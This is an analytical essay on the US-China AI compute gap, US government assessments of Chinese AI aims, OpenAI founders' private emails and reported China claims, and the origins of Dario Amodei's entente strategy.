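Huawei sold more chips than expected. Blablová and Rahman reported in July 2025 that it was aiming for 400,000 Ascend 910 chips that year. But by the end of March 2026 it had sold 600,000 910Bs and 907,000 newer 910Cs, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). If it made only 200,000 in 2024, that leaves 1.3 million for the next fifteen months. Either Huawei grew much faster than planned or the 2024 figure was too low. Since a 910C combines two 910B processors, these sales would have taken about 2.4 million processors, and the 2 million or more from TSMC could have covered most of them. The growth is therefore weak evidence that Chinese factories had caught up.

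Chinese developers came to rely more on domestic chips. Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips came out in January 2024. By 2026 the delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. Tom's Hardware reported that the research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%, partly because the Chinese government was pushing companies to buy domestic chips.

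The best evidence of what Huawei has built comes from satellite images. Cottier and Bye studied its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, estimated how much heat these could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales records over time to judge which chips were probably inside. They estimated that 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were in operation. Together these equal 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

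Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Horinger reached its current size in August 2026, exactly two years after Google's record-holding site reached 80,000 H100-equivalents. By that measure, China was two years behind in the size of its largest sites, although two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger. The gap was not about to close, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028, while the world record has been doubling every seven months.

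By late 2026, China had not caught up with the US in computing power, despite Altman's warning. Writing in *Freedom Frequency*, a Hoover Institution publication, Dan Wang put the US advantage at about seven to one (*America and China*), and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) put it at nine to one. The 2025 ratio of five to one came from a different method, so these figures don't show that the gap widened. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap has stayed about the same.

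The gap in production was even wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much as the whole United States in 2026. A large part of the reason was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which was restricted in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories make more.

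Looser US export controls could increase China's computing power sooner than Chinese chip production could. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculated that if the US allowed exports of three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

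## What did US government reports say about China's AI capability and aims?

The White House in October 2024 and a commission that advises Congress in November both wrote that China wanted to lead the world in AI and that American companies were ahead. Neither gave evidence that China was trying to build AGI. The commission still called for a race to AGI, while citing estimates that put Chinese models one to two years behind.

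Only two of the main public assessments existed when Altman and Amodei wrote their warnings. One was the Pentagon's 2023 report on China's military, which Fox News reported covered China's aim of leading in AI by 2030 and its strength in facial recognition and language processing. The other was the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2024), which the intelligence agencies finished in February and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published on 11 March. The White House memorandum came out on 24 October, 13 days after Amodei's essay. The commission's report followed in November and the Pentagon's in December, too late to have informed either man unless he saw a draft.

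### Where officials placed China

In their chapter on China, the intelligence agencies compared China with the United States in other technologies, but did not compare the two countries' AI models. They wrote that China "now rivals the United States" in DNA-sequencing equipment and some basic research. They said Chinese manufacturers were making fairly advanced chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining, but would struggle to produce the best chips in volume without access to machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The agencies used information available up to 22 January, more than three months before DeepSeek-V2, so they could not have taken account of the models that impressed people later that year.

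President Biden was clearer about who led. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), he wrote that the US had benefited from a head start, but that competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend more on research than US developers could match without government help. He did not name China or mention AGI. He also ordered his economic advisers to assess the US AI industry's competitive position, and the threats to it, within 180 days, so the White House apparently still wanted a systematic comparison after Altman and Amodei had both published.

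Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented the memorandum the same day at the National Defense University in Washington. Sullivan (2024) said that American companies led the world in frontier AI, but that "our lead is not guaranteed". Altman had written almost the same thing in July. The similar wording doesn't show who influenced whom, and neither sentence gives the size of the lead.

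Much of Sullivan's concern was that the US could have the best models and still lose its advantage if rivals adopted AI faster in their armed forces and spy agencies. He said experts disagreed widely, with some expecting AI to improve ever faster within the decade and others thinking progress had slowed or soon would. He wanted a policy that would work in either case, so he did not need to assume that AGI was near or that China was about to reach it.

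The most detailed public comparison of models came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of its annual report. The commission drew on a hearing, conversations with experts and published research. It wrote that most experts believed the US was ahead in generative AI, and it cited these views:

| Date | Who gave the view | Where Chinese models stood |
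|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | More than a dozen industry insiders and engineers | At least a year behind |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba | At least two years behind |
| June 2024 | Analysts | Two models, from Baidu and Zhipu, similar to GPT-4 by some measures |
| July 2024 | Chinese exhibitors at a conference in Shanghai | Level with leading US models |

The first two estimates were reasonable for the spring. By Epoch AI's later measure, the best Chinese model was almost 14 months behind when DeepSeek-V2 came out in May. The gap had fallen to about four months by September, but the commission's November report didn't include a newer estimate. The comparison with GPT-4 is consistent with a gap of more than a year, because GPT-4 was already 15 months old in June.

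The commission, which had called for a race, also understated how advanced Chinese AI already was. It left DeepSeek out of its account of generative models. The test results it described were for Chinese chatbots from 2023, and it recalled a Baidu demonstration that turned out to be prerecorded. It repeated a newspaper's claim from February that Chinese companies relied almost entirely on American open models. That was out of date by May, when DeepSeek published a design of its own. On 20 November, the day after the commission released its report, DeepSeek announced its first reasoning model.

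The report's best evidence of rapid Chinese progress was China's growing share of top AI researchers. Of the world's top 2% of AI researchers, 12% worked in China in 2022, up from less than 3% in 2019, while the American share fell from 65% to 57%. A country can gain researchers for years before its models improve, so these figures were a better reason to expect progress than the chatbots of 2023.

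In the chapter, the commission called the US and China "neck-and-neck" in emerging technologies as a whole, so quoting the phrase about AI alone would be misleading. China had a clear advantage in batteries, and the US led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power.

According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon told Congress in December 2025 that China had been catching up in generative AI, and that Chinese developers' progress on language models in 2024 had brought them closer to the leading US models. This supports Altman's concern about speed, but an assessment made with a year's hindsight is weak evidence of what anyone knew in July 2024.

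### What officials said about China's aims

US officials were more definite about China's aims than about its capability. In its February assessment, the ODNI wrote that China sought to become a scientific and technological superpower and to use that position for economic, political and military gain. It listed AI as one of five priorities, alongside energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors. It said China was pursuing them through investment, recruitment and academic collaboration, as well as theft and cyber operations.

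The agencies showed little of their evidence, which is normal for public versions of classified work. The only dollar figure they gave in this passage was for a Chinese state-owned company, which planned to invest at least $13.7 billion in emerging industries. That money was for chips, biotechnology and new materials as well as AI, so the figure is weak evidence of how much China was spending on frontier models.

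Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, told a Senate committee in March 2024 that he was increasingly worried that someone might steal AI models, CyberScoop reported. The week before, authorities in California had arrested a Chinese national accused of taking AI material from Google, his former employer, and sharing it with companies in China. In October, Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" aimed to obtain American AI advances and use them for their own security.

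Military officials wrote mainly about weapons, surveillance and command. The executive summary of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2024) describes China's vision of "intelligentized warfare", in which armed forces use AI and other advanced technologies at every level. SpaceNews noted a new emphasis on AI and satellites, which China was using to track American forces and aim its weapons more precisely. The Pentagon released the report on 18 December, but it covers events only through early 2024.

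The commission reported that, of almost 2,000 contracts China's armed forces awarded between April and November 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI. Autonomous vehicles made up 38% of those, and command and control only 4%. The commission warned that the sample was limited and predated ChatGPT.

A drone that recognises ships doesn't need a model that can write essays and prove theorems. China could therefore be strong in military image recognition while its language models trailed, and a military could benefit from AI long before its country reached the frontier. The commission added that national security probably needs only a fraction of the computing power that the commercial market does. The chip shortage that frustrated DeepSeek might therefore hardly affect the Chinese armed forces. US officials had good reasons to worry about Chinese AI whether or not the capability gap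 was closing, so their concern is only weak evidence that it was.

In March 2025 the intelligence agencies used sharper language, writing that China was seeking to displace the US as the top AI power by 2030, according to Turkistan Times' *China remains top military and cyber threat to US, intelligence report says* (2025). This goal wasn't new, since China's 2017 national plan had the same target date, but the wording showed how seriously the agencies took it.

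### The call for a Manhattan Project

The commission made 32 recommendations to Congress on 19 November 2024. MeriTalk reported that the first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The commission proposed multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts orders for them ahead of others.

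The report defined AGI loosely, as a system that was at least as good as people across all kinds of thinking and that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard and fall well short of the second, so Congress could not have told from this definition when the programme had succeeded.

The evidence in the chapter doesn't support the recommendation. The commission examined chips, cloud computing, models, data and researchers without mentioning AGI, and described no Chinese programme to build it. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter complained on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". That criticism is fair when applied to the claim that there was already a race to AGI.

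A defender of the commission's recommendation could argue that the US should want AGI first whether or not China was trying to build it. The commission came close to this argument when it wrote that whoever led in technologies with a first-mover advantage would tip the global balance of power. Because the argument relies on high stakes, it needs a rough probability that China would build AGI first and a comparison with the risks of racing. The commission gave neither with its recommendation.

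The recommendation also was not independent confirmation of what Altman and Amodei had said. It came after both of their texts, and the commissioners may have picked up the idea of a race from the industry. It would also have sent public money to companies like Altman's and Amodei's. By February 2025, when two commissioners discussed the proposal with Axios (2025), it suited the political mood in Washington, where both parties wanted to outcompete China and few politicians planned to regulate AI companies heavily.

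### Was China racing to AGI?

In 2024 the Chinese government, as distinct from Chinese companies, mostly talked about putting AI to use. Premier Li Qiang introduced AI Plus on 5 March, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26*. The initiative aimed to modernize traditional industries and spread digital technology through the rest of the economy. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* argues that China has long-term development goals and that Silicon Valley, not China, is pursuing superintelligence.

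The spending figures in the commission's chapter fit this view. The largest sums went to chips and data centres, which can serve almost any kind of AI. China's main semiconductor fund raised $47.5 billion in May 2024. By June the government had put about $6.2 billion into a national network of data centres, and other sources had put in more than $28.4 billion. The commission also cited researchers who found that most of the state's investment funds for strategic industries fell short of their goals, partly because of poor management and fear of risk.

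A Manhattan Project brings scarce resources together in one place, but China had about 50 companies developing AI models in June 2024. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained in July that there were too many models and that they wasted computing power. The state had pooled scarce advanced chips in some large data centres, but at least 16 local governments offered companies coupons for cheap computing time there, which suggests that officials intended many developers to share the chips.

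The Chinese government also required companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a chatbot's answers were "safe" before offering it to the public. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government that believed it was in a desperate race to AGI might have relaxed these rules, although it might also have considered political control worth the delay.

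The Chinese government could have wanted both wide use of AI and the most powerful models. The commission cited a study that found China struggled to spread AI innovations through its universities and industries. If so, AI Plus may have been meant to fix this weakness. China's 2017 plan already aimed for world leadership in AI theory as well as applications. The state also has a record of large technical programmes, including the one that produced its atomic bomb in 1964. Under Xi Jinping, the Communist Party has tightened its control over laboratories, and in 2023 it set up a central commission to direct science and technology. These changes would make it easier to organise a crash programme if Xi wanted one.

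At least one Chinese company, DeepSeek, wanted to build AGI, which it called its ultimate goal in its December 2024 technical report on V3. Its founder had funded the work with money from his hedge fund, so the goal is better evidence of what he and his staff wanted than of what the state wanted. But the Chinese government could take over or direct a private laboratory's work once it saw how valuable that work was. Someone who fears what an autocracy would do with AGI therefore has reason to care about DeepSeek's progress even if China's leaders were not pursuing AGI themselves.

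A government can change its policy in weeks, but data centres and chip factories take years to build, so China's shortage of computing power would have slowed any late start. A secret project would have had to draw on the same supply of chips as everyone else. China had many times the number of chips that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so it could have hidden a project as large as the leading American ones of 2022 or 2023, but hiding one big enough to overtake the US would have been much harder.

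The public evidence suggests that in 2024 the Chinese state wanted to lead in AI broadly and left private companies free to pursue AGI, but had not organised a race to build it. It was fair to warn that a race could start, but no one had shown that China was already racing.

### What secret briefings could have added

Company leaders may have known things that officials left out of these documents. ODNI offered policymakers more information "in a classified setting". The White House memorandum has a classified annex, which deals partly with adversaries' use of AI. The law requires the Pentagon to write its China report in both secret and public versions. Sullivan said he had met the heads of AI laboratories, among many others, over the previous four years.

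His speech on the memorandum also described an order to share information with AI developers to help them protect themselves against hackers and spies. That order came after Altman's article and Amodei's essay. But officials may well have contacted the companies earlier, since Wray had said in March that law enforcement agencies were stepping up efforts to secure the industry. Outsiders cannot rule out that either man received a classified briefing about China before he wrote.

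The public record can show that a claim went beyond the public evidence and that readers had little reason to accept it at the time, but it can't show that the speaker had no better evidence. Altman or Amodei may have had information they couldn't disclose, and any judgment about whether their private beliefs were justified has to allow for that.

Sullivan had access to classified intelligence, and he said publicly that American companies led in frontier AI. He might have kept quiet about a secret Chinese breakthrough, but he would have been less likely to contradict the intelligence he had seen. The agencies were therefore probably not telling company leaders in private that Chinese models had caught up with American ones.

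A briefing about theft is much easier to imagine, because it would have served the purpose of the October order. An executive who learned that Chinese spies were after his company's models could sincerely take a harder line on China without changing his estimate of the capability gap. That would be a change of strategy caused by evidence about China's behaviour rather than its models.

Secret information can also be wrong, as the American estimates of Soviet missiles were in 1960. And company leaders sometimes informed the intelligence agencies themselves, as Altman reportedly did about China in 2017. If officials later repeated such claims to other executives, those executives would have heard the industry's own opinion presented as the government's.

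In July 2024, Altman based his warning on China's 2017 plan. The plan had been public for seven years, so readers could check it themselves.

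## What did OpenAI's early leaders say about China in private?

OpenAI's founders wrote to one another many times about the danger of losing to Google. In the messages that are now public, they discussed China as a threat only once, in July 2017. According to press accounts from 2026, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had a huge project to build AGI, and asked for money to match it. Brockman reportedly suggested that same year that OpenAI get world powers, including China and Russia, to bid against one another for its technology. Concern about China at OpenAI was therefore at least seven years old when Altman published his article, but it doesn't look much like a settled conviction.

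Most of the messages became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and others, and left its board in February 2018. He later sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. Both sides released old emails, and a federal jury in California heard the case in spring 2026.

### The emails of 21 July 2017

On 21 July 2017, Musk forwarded Brockman and Sutskever a *New York Times* article about China's new national AI plan, a plan that Altman would cite seven years later. Musk wrote, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," and added that this might be "another reason to change course". OpenAI (2024) published the email during the lawsuit.

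Brockman answered ten hours later that he agreed completely. He thought OpenAI should stay a research non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company that also worked on hardware in 2018, and then turn into a "Government project (when: ??)". A blacked-out passage follows. Musk replied that he had a tentative plan and wanted to talk at the weekend.

Musk was afraid of theft. He was reacting to the Chinese government's goals and wrote nothing about how good Chinese AI was. Fear of theft is a better argument for secrecy than for making a profit, and secrecy doesn't appear in the visible part of Brockman's list.

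Musk's word "another" matters because he and his colleagues already had reasons to change course. The court exhibits in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) include a December 2016 email in which Musk told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because DeepMind was moving fast and OpenAI lacked urgency. On 12 July 2017, nine days before the China exchange, Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to go from 600 AI chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and would eventually need large amounts of capital. The next day, Brockman noted after a meeting that he, Musk and Sutskever all thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure.

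China also soon dropped out of the discussion. In August, OpenAI's software beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called that the "triggering event" for OpenAI's next step. In the negotiations that followed, the founders argued about shares, board seats and who would control AGI. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk they wanted to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and named Demis Hassabis and Musk himself as possible dictators. If fear of China had been an important motive for the change, it should have come up in these negotiations.

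The exchange is some evidence, though not strong, that Musk and Brockman had a long-held conviction about China. They told each other in private that they were worried about China long before there were any Chinese language models to worry about. But the worry supported a change they already wanted, and there is little other sign of it. The exchange is hardly evidence of Altman's views, since he wasn't among the named recipients.

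Six months later, in a January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman gave a rather different view. He wrote that OpenAI should communicate a "better red than dead" outlook, using a Cold War slogan of people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. He meant that OpenAI would not risk destroying the world to win a close race, because it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. Google was the rival under discussion, so the slogan wasn't a policy on China. Still, it would be an odd choice for someone who thought the US had to beat a communist state to AGI.

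### How often they worried about Google

In at least a dozen of the released messages from 2015 to 2018, OpenAI's founders or their close colleagues worried about Google or DeepMind, which Google owns. These are some of them, with the China email for comparison:

| Date | Writer | Worry |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman | Humanity probably can't stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first |
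| February 2016 | Musk | A victory for DeepMind would be very bad news |
| December 2016 | Musk | OpenAI is not on course to catch up with DeepMind |
| July 2017 | Musk | China will do whatever it takes to get OpenAI's work |
| September 2017 | Brockman and Sutskever | Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship |
| January 2018 | Musk | OpenAI is certain to fail against Google |
| December 2018 | Musk | OpenAI has a 0% chance of mattering beside DeepMind and Google without drastic change |

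The word "Chinese" also appears in two progress reports in the emails, but only to describe the exercise balls that OpenAI was teaching a robot hand to spin.

The sample somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Musk wrote or received most of these messages, and he was preoccupied with DeepMind, which he said was causing him "extreme mental stress". People who wanted his money had good reason to write to him about Google. But Google mostly came up in passing, in emails about salaries, chips or a company name. A similar worry about China would probably have come up in the same way.

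Google was also the company OpenAI's early leaders expected to copy them. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, warned that by publishing its research, a small lab might be helping Google "for free", because Google could reproduce any advance with far more computing power. In 2024 American leaders made much the same argument about China.

These private estimates may have overrated OpenAI's competitors. In February 2016 Musk thought that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. In the same email he wrote that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors." By early 2018 he saw no hope for OpenAI unless it changed drastically, and he told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he had lost confidence in its ability to compete with "Google/Deepmind", according to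 Lawler (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Less than five years later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and Google had to catch up.

OpenAI raised billions in between, so Musk's forecast was partly a warning that his colleagues heeded. But he was too pessimistic about competing with a rival he knew well. Sutskever had worked at Google, and the founders competed with DeepMind for the same researchers. They knew far less about Chinese labs, so their private fears about China, however sincere, would deserve even less weight as evidence.

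Musk's maxim is sensible for deciding how hard to work, because a company that overestimates its rivals only wastes some effort but may go out of business if it underestimates them. The maxim becomes a problem if someone who follows it reports the inflated estimate to someone else as fact. A government that hears from several such people, each adding a margin for safety, will end up with an estimate of the threat that none of them would defend as a best guess.

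### The reported warning to US intelligence officials

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), they reported that Altman told US intelligence officials at a 2017 meeting that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he replied, "I've heard things." He repeated the claim at several meetings and promised evidence, but never supplied it.

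Intelligence officials looked into the claim and found no sign of such a project. One of them told the reporters that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". Landymore writes in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* that this official concluded Altman had made it all up, which goes further than the quotation. Altman could have used the claim as a sales pitch and still believed it. He might have heard an exaggerated account of the State Council's plan, which came out that same year.

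Later events also count against the claim. A crash programme begun in 2017 should have left evidence by 2024, when Chinese language models were only just catching up with GPT-4.

The private meetings were also requests for money. An executive asking officials for billions of dollars has as much reason to exaggerate as one speaking publicly, and perhaps more, since nobody outside the room can correct him. In his released emails to colleagues, Altman doesn't mention China as a threat.

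According to Kanchwala, Altman also changed his emphasis to suit his listeners. He stressed urgency and national competition to officials, and the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to people worried about safety. He could have believed both, since a technology can be dangerous enough to need international rules and important enough that a country wants to be first. But he would also be likely to choose his arguments by audience if he were using them instrumentally.

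In September 2017, his colleagues Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that they couldn't fully trust his judgment, because his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They weren't writing about China, but they knew him well and had no lawsuit or rival company to consider at the time.

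If the story is accurate, it supports the view that he used the claim about China instrumentally, or that he held a convenient belief he never checked. It also makes it less likely that Chinese progress in 2024 changed his strategy. If he told officials in 2017 that China was already racing to AGI, he did not get the idea from DeepSeek-V2, although the new models may have made him more confident of it.

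In a January 2018 email, Brockman called the "moral high ground" OpenAI's biggest tool. He wrote that OpenAI should keep it by giving the government trusted, unbiased advice, since officials mistrusted what other companies told them.

### The "countries plan"

The same investigation described what OpenAI staff called the "countries plan". In 2017 Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, presented ways to avoid an AI arms race, including an international body for cooperation on safety. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, Brockman then proposed almost the opposite, that OpenAI could enrich itself by playing world powers against one another, perhaps in a bidding war that would include China and Russia.

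Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, compared the plan to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Three governments might all prefer that nobody paid for AGI, but each would pay because, if only the other two did, it might face rivals with an overwhelming weapon. Clark pointed out that the plan implicitly made it dangerous for a country not to give OpenAI money.

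A junior researcher remembered thinking during a meeting about the plan that it was insane. The company's leaders dropped the plan some months later, after employees talked about quitting. Hedley said that Altman always gave more weight to losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers.

OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous". It says that people discussed at a high level how to encourage cooperation between nations, and that nobody took a plan of this kind seriously. *The New Yorker*, which says it reviewed documents from the time, maintains that the plan was real and that executives liked it.

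The story was already public in 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that year, said on a podcast that several people had told him of a plan to sell AGI through a bidding war between the US, China and Russia (Al-Sibai, *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War*). In September 2026, *The Atlantic* also described a plan involving the three countries and access to future AGI. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) connects the plan with the tensions that preceded Amodei's departure from OpenAI. Three accounts are better evidence than one, but Aschenbrenner's is secondhand, and all three may go back to the same few former employees.

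The question of sincerity doesn't depend heavily on which account is right, because neither has OpenAI's leaders believing that democracies must get AGI first and keep it from autocracies. If Brockman wanted an auction, he was willing to consider selling AGI to the Chinese government, or at least to pretend that he might. If OpenAI's version is correct, its leaders were considering how to include China in a cooperative arrangement. The countries plan is therefore the best evidence that keeping AGI from autocracies was not a long-held conviction, at least for Brockman and whichever other executives liked the plan.

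It is harder to reconcile with the emails of July 2017, in which Brockman agreed that China would do anything to get OpenAI's technology. He may have changed his mind within months or not thought about it carefully. The two ideas are also less contradictory than they look, since a seller who hopes for a high price has reason to fear that a buyer will steal the goods.

### The same argument with different rivals

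In an email of May 2015, Altman argued that someone was going to build AGI anyway, so it would be better for his own group to build it than Google. He would use versions of this argument for years. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as summarized by Wink (2025), describes Altman telling people that if OpenAI did not race ahead, Google or China would. In 2024 the rivals in his argument were authoritarian governments.

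Hao disputes that someone else would have done what OpenAI did if OpenAI had not. A Chinese researcher told her that nobody outside Silicon Valley could have raised more than a billion dollars without a clear purpose. That is a fair point about the years before ChatGPT, but a much weaker one about 2024, when Chinese companies had seen that large language models worked and were spending heavily to build them.

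Google's best model was still well ahead of any Chinese one in July 2024, so a change in which rival was closest to OpenAI can't explain why Altman wrote about China. He may sincerely have come to think that an authoritarian government would be a much worse winner than a rival company. He may also have noticed that the US government might help build power plants to beat China, but not to help one American company beat another.

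Little evidence suggests that he drew such a sharp line between governments in OpenAI's first years. In a public interview in 2015, he asked how anyone would decide which of Google, the US government, the Chinese government or the terrorist group ISIS should get AI if only one could have it. OccupySF's *OPEN AI’S PITCH TO TRUMP*, a repost of an article from *The Intercept*, quotes the interview. He was arguing that nobody should have AI alone. That view is compatible with disliking the Chinese government, but it is very different from a plan for a US-led coalition.

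Aschenbrenner's dismissal is some evidence of how OpenAI treated the subject closer to 2024. He says he sent the company's leaders a memo warning that the Chinese Communist Party might steal important secrets about its algorithms, and that the human resources department called the memo racist and unconstructive. OpenAI disagrees with how he has described its work. If his account of the memo is right, the company reprimanded an employee for a warning that Altman, its chief executive, published in a national newspaper not long afterwards. That would suggest a late change, either in what Altman believed or in what he found useful to say. But the human resources department's reaction may not have reflected Altman's views, and Aschenbrenner is unlikely to be neutral about why he lost his job.

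By December 2024, OpenAI was using the argument in its dispute with Musk. In the post that made the China emails public, the company wrote that it was critical for the US to remain the global leader in AI. American leadership has no bearing on the post's subject, which was whether Musk had wanted a for-profit company in 2017.

### Limits of the private record

Neither side in the lawsuit published emails to inform people about China. OpenAI released the July 2017 exchange because it shows Musk proposing to change course, which supported the company's argument that he had wanted a for-profit himself. OpenAI's 2024 post left out Musk's offer to give Brockman, Sutskever and others Tesla cars that the public could not yet buy, which appears in The Verge's summary of the same exchange, Exhibit 631 at the trial. The blacked-out text is a more serious gap, because it comes directly after the words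 about a government project, where one would most expect to find more about China.

Brockman's private diary is potentially the best source, since he presumably didn't expect a jury to read it. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Xu, 2026) reports that he had to defend entries about his reservations over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. But the lawyers used the diary selectively. Musk's lawyer accused Brockman of inventing an explanation for the trial, and OpenAI's lawyer responded by reading out two sentences from the same entry that supported Brockman (Lopatto, 2026). A passage about China could have stayed out of court because it helped neither side.

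The verdict doesn't help answer these questions either, because nobody asked the jurors whether Altman had misled intelligence officials or whether Brockman had planned an auction. The judge said the case came down to whom the jurors believed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported, but those claims were about the company's mission and Musk's money.

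Most of the people who tell those two stories have something at stake. Clark helped found Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Hedley is defending advice that the company rejected. OpenAI had a lot to lose from a story about offering AGI to Russia, because it was preparing to go public at a valuation of about $1 trillion when the investigation appeared (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*). The intelligence official had less obvious reasons to distort the truth, but was recalling meetings from about nine years earlier.

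The largest gap in the emails is their limited coverage of 2023 and 2024. Musk and OpenAI's leaders wrote to each other less after he left the board in 2018, so the emails mostly cover the years when Google was the rival. To find out whether Chinese models changed Altman's mind, one would need to see what he wrote to his colleagues in the weeks after DeepSeek-V2 came out.

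## Where did Dario Amodei's strategy towards China come from?

Amodei's strategy came mostly from his view of authoritarian government, which he seems to have held before 2024, and from Washington's existing chip policy. He followed Chinese developers closely, but he based very little of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* on their achievements. He changed his strategy in September 2026 because AI systems were becoming harder to control, not because of anything China had done.

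### What the entente strategy assumes

The strategy takes up only a few paragraphs of a long essay. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, his term for systems that outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and run in millions of copies. The coalition would use its lead to achieve "robust military superiority" (the stick) and to offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it (the carrot). He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, a 1950s US programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the contest.

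This plan needs at least four things to be true:

| Assumption | Bearing of the Chinese models of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI gives its owner a decisive military advantage | None, since no such system existed |
| Democracies can control the supply of chips | A little, since efficient models get more out of each chip |
| The coalition can gain a clear lead | Direct, since fast followers make a lead harder to get |
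| Other countries will trade their support for AI's benefits | Some, since free Chinese models make the offer less valuable |

Chinese progress made the strategy more urgent but also less likely to work. There would be little need for it if China were ten years behind, but a coalition might not be able to pull clear if the gap were only ten weeks. An author reacting to new Chinese models would have had to address both points. Amodei discussed neither in his section on governance, and he named no Chinese model or company. His main evidence about China was that trade hadn't made the country more liberal, despite US policymakers' expectations twenty years earlier, and this was already true in 2020.

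In 2024 Amodei mostly took for granted that a lead in powerful AI would bring military dominance, and he defended that assumption later. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he compared a war against a country with powerful AI to a war between humans and mice. He was not sure that nuclear weapons would protect the weaker side, because AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) called Amodei's case that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should count for so little. His objection is strong if the lead is a few months between similar systems, but weaker if only one side has anything like the systems Amodei described, which nobody can test yet.

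The assumption about chips depends on timing. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He said this hardly mattered because the decisive period would be 2026, 2027 or, at the latest, 2030. He thought export controls could stop a company from getting a million chips, though not tens of thousands. Anyone who expects powerful AI only in 2040 therefore has much less reason to favor his strategy.

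A coalition of democracies may be stronger than the US alone. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure, but that several could pool land, electricity, capital and suppliers. It also calculated that doubling the price of electricity would cost a US data centre less than a one-year delay would. Partners that can build quickly may therefore be worth more than partners with cheap power.

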